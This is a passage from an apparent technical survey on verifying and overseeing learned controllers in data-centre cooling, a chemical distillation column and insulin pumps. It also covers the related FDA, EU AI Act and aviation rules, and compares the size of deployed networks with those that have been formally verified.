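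In three-month tests at two sites, BCOOLER used 9 percent less energy than the rule-based controller at one and 13 percent less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore classes the work as two live field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. Luo and colleagues do not report how often control fell back to the old controller, which would have helped show how well the limits worked.

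*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the earlier system for Google's data centres that BCOOLER builds on. Google's software checks each action against constraints that the data-centre operators define, and the local control system then checks it against its own list. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the handover to conventional rules is gradual to avoid sudden changes. Google started with a narrow operating range, accepting smaller energy savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

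Gamble and Gao report savings of about 30 percent, but do not state the limits or how they were chosen. Their account is a company blog post, and independent evidence is limited. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted Google's earlier claim of 40 percent for its lack of peer review. It also cites savings of 14 to 21 percent from a learned controller in another production data centre. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) still describes the use of deep reinforcement learning in large data centres as at an early stage, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that evidence from deployment lags behind the algorithms.

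### A distillation column

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, uses a learned policy to control a column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Yokogawa (2023), the supplier, announced it as the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. The policy sets two valves that operators used to adjust about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

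Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article, describes how the companies introduced the policy. They trained it on a simulator built from plant data, and retrained it if engineers could not explain its behaviour or see a clear energy benefit. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. After that, the policy controlled the valves directly, within rule-based limits. The plant's existing alarms and interlocks, which act automatically when conditions become dangerous, stayed active. Operators can stop the policy and return to the conventional control system.

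In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say that the policy keeps the level within 5 percent of its target and that they hope to reach 2 percent. The companies' accounts do not specify the rule-based limits, how engineers chose them, or whether operators may change the target level.

During the first 35 days of direct control, several operators called a colleague to ask whether they could stop the policy, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They had a way to stop it but could not tell whether its unfamiliar actions were a good reason to.

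The 35-day run ended without a manual takeover or an off-specification product. Over the following year, the column used about 40 percent less steam than under manual control, and ENEOS Materials now reports more than four years of operation without model-related problems. If each day were an independent trial, 35 successful days would put the daily failure probability below 8.2 percent with 95 percent confidence. Four years would lower that bound to about 0.2 percent. But successive days are not independent, and the record covers only the settings that operators used.

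The companies also revised the policy during the project. In its announcement, Yokogawa said the same model could stay in use after maintenance work modified the plant, and cited this as evidence of robustness. According to its later account, a new version replaced the earlier one in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. If both refer to the same shutdown, the claim of robustness is weaker than it sounds.

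### Insulin pumps with adjustable targets

An automated insulin system reads a glucose sensor and adjusts a pump worn by the patient, who is usually also the operator and can change the target glucose level. In December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Insulet to widen the range of targets for its Omnipod 5 algorithm from 110–150 to 100–150 milligrams per decilitre. Innolitics (2025) reproduces the clearance letter and Insulet's summary of the evidence. Insulet does not describe the algorithm as a learned policy, but the case shows what evidence a regulator accepted for a wider range of settings.

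Doctors commonly count glucose below 70 as too low, so lowering the target from 110 to 100 cuts the margin above that level by a quarter. To support the change, Insulet ran a simulated clinical trial, compared its results at a target of 100 with real-world results at 110, and concluded that the new target met its criteria for being no worse. The evidence therefore covers one step beyond the targets already tested, and the result depends on how well the simulation represents patients. Insulet's public summary does not give the number of simulated patients or the difference that would have counted as worse.

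Users can switch to a manual mode, in which the pump delivers background insulin according to their own programme. Innolitics reports that if the sensor sends no data for 20 minutes, the system delivers no more than the preprogrammed background dose until valid readings return. Users can also turn on a temporary exercise override, which raises the target to 150 and reduces insulin delivery because insulin may act more strongly during exercise.

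Limits on individual settings may not be enough when settings interact. Another insulin controller listed by Innolitics lets users choose a glucose safety limit between 67 and 110 and a correction range between 87 and 180. Unless the software also compares the two settings, a user could choose allowed values for both and still set the safety limit at 110, above the bottom of a correction range that starts at 90. The chiller managers' conflicting constraints caused the same kind of problem.

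Researchers have also tried a neural network in this role. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reviews a trial by Pryor and colleagues in which six adults spent a week using a network that imitated an existing algorithm. In a retrospective analysis, 99 percent of the network's small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the original's, and none differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. Participants' average glucose was slightly lower than during a week of usual care. These results are encouraging, but agreement on 99 percent of recorded doses does not establish the error bound needed for the original controller's guarantees to apply to the network.

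### What the rules require

The FDA's requirements for these insulin controllers apply whether or not the algorithm is learned. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires manufacturers to provide clinical data that represent the intended patients and relevant situations, and to show in a study that intended users can operate the device safely. Manufacturers must also trace every identified hazard to a validated control. The device must keep treatment safe when communication fails, keep operating safely when it receives data outside specified bounds, and record commands, alarms and malfunctions.

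A manufacturer must provide evidence for the settings it offers as part of the device's intended use. That evidence can come from trials or, as it did for Insulet, from a simulation. The FDA does not explicitly ask for proof that every permitted setting is safe.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses human control more directly, requiring providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limitations, notice malfunctions, and avoid relying on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or override its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

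Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make intervention possible, but it does not require a verified range of settings. The phrase "safe state" implies some analysis, because the provider has to know where the plant can safely stop and whether it can get there. Elsewhere, the Act requires risk management and testing, which could cover the settings offered to operators, but it does not require a proof. A monitor that refuses some settings seems compatible with Article 14 if the operator can still override the system's output or stop it.

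The Act's duties for high-risk AI cover only some controllers, such as those that are safety components in certain critical infrastructure or in certain products that already need an outside safety assessment. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

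In aviation, ASTM International's standard F3269 covers the monitor-and-fallback arrangement. It lets developers focus their assurance work on the safety monitor, the switch and the recovery function instead of the complex aircraft function that these parts guard. For an operator setting, this means showing that the monitor and the recovery function work at every value the operator can choose, even if nobody has verified the learned policy.

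In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency comes closer to asking for a verified range. It asks applicants to define the operating conditions for which they designed a learned component, and to show that the component performs as intended under them. An applicant who includes a setting among those conditions must also support its range with evidence. The agency accepts several kinds of evidence and does not require a formal proof.

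In the process industry, ENEOS Materials avoids the gap that IEC 61511 leaves for neural networks by keeping its interlocks separate from the learned policy. Fink and colleagues name three newer documents that do address machine learning: ISO/PAS 8800 for cars, ISO/IEC 24029 and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469. All three recommend formal methods for high-risk systems.

They also recommend a procedure for turning a safety requirement into something a verifier can check. A safety engineer first states the requirement, a control engineer turns it into specific limits, and a formal-methods expert writes those limits in the verifier's language. The chiller project shows why this can take several rounds. The managers could recognise a violation when they saw one but struggled to list all their limits in advance.

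### How large are deployed systems?

Published figures allow only a rough comparison between deployed systems and those that researchers have verified. The first row of the table is the quadrotor from the verification competition.

| System | States or measurements | Size of learned part | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor benchmark | 12 | 192 neurons | Proof for a fixed time |
| Building cooling, BCOOLER | 50 | 10 networks, each with at least 6,528 neurons | Two field experiments |
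| Google data-centre cooling | Thousands of sensors | Not reported | Operation in several data centres |
| ENEOS distillation column | Not reported | Not reported | Over four years of operation |
| Insulin network | Not reported | 11 Kb | One-week trial with six adults |

Each of BCOOLER's ten networks has a shared layer of 128 neurons and two more layers of 128 for each of its 25 predictions. Together, the networks therefore have at least 65,000 neurons, about 340 times as many as the quadrotor's.

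Neuron count alone doesn't prevent verification of such networks. Fink and colleagues report that verification tools have handled networks with tens of thousands of ReLU neurons when checking a single pass from input to output. The cooling-tower work at CERN also checked single-pass properties, such as whether the network can command a fan speed within a given range. Verifying the closed loop is much harder. Splitting the range of each of BCOOLER's 50 measurements in two would give about 10¹⁵ boxes. At the rate achieved for the quadrotor with lidar, which has eight inputs and a far smaller network, checking them all would take about 38 years. A good verifier would not need to split every input, but each box would take longer to check with a larger network.

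BCOOLER has other features that the proofs in earlier sections exclude. The engineers had neither an accurate simulator of the plant nor equations for it. The program scores up to 100,000 candidate actions and picks among them, rather than computing its action in a single pass through a network. In 5 percent of its decisions, or about 14 a day, it is designed to try a promising action whose effect is uncertain. The engineers also retrained the networks every day, so a proof about one day's controller would not apply to the next day's.

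The insulin network is much closer to the size researchers can verify. If its 11 Kb are kilobytes and each weight takes four bytes, it has at most about 2,800 weights. Four tools verified the cruise-control benchmark, whose network has about 1,800. The greater obstacle is modeling the patient, whose response to insulin changes with factors such as exercise. A verifier could check a range of glucose targets for a mathematical model of a patient, but the manufacturer would still have to show that the model's bounds cover the people who use the pump.
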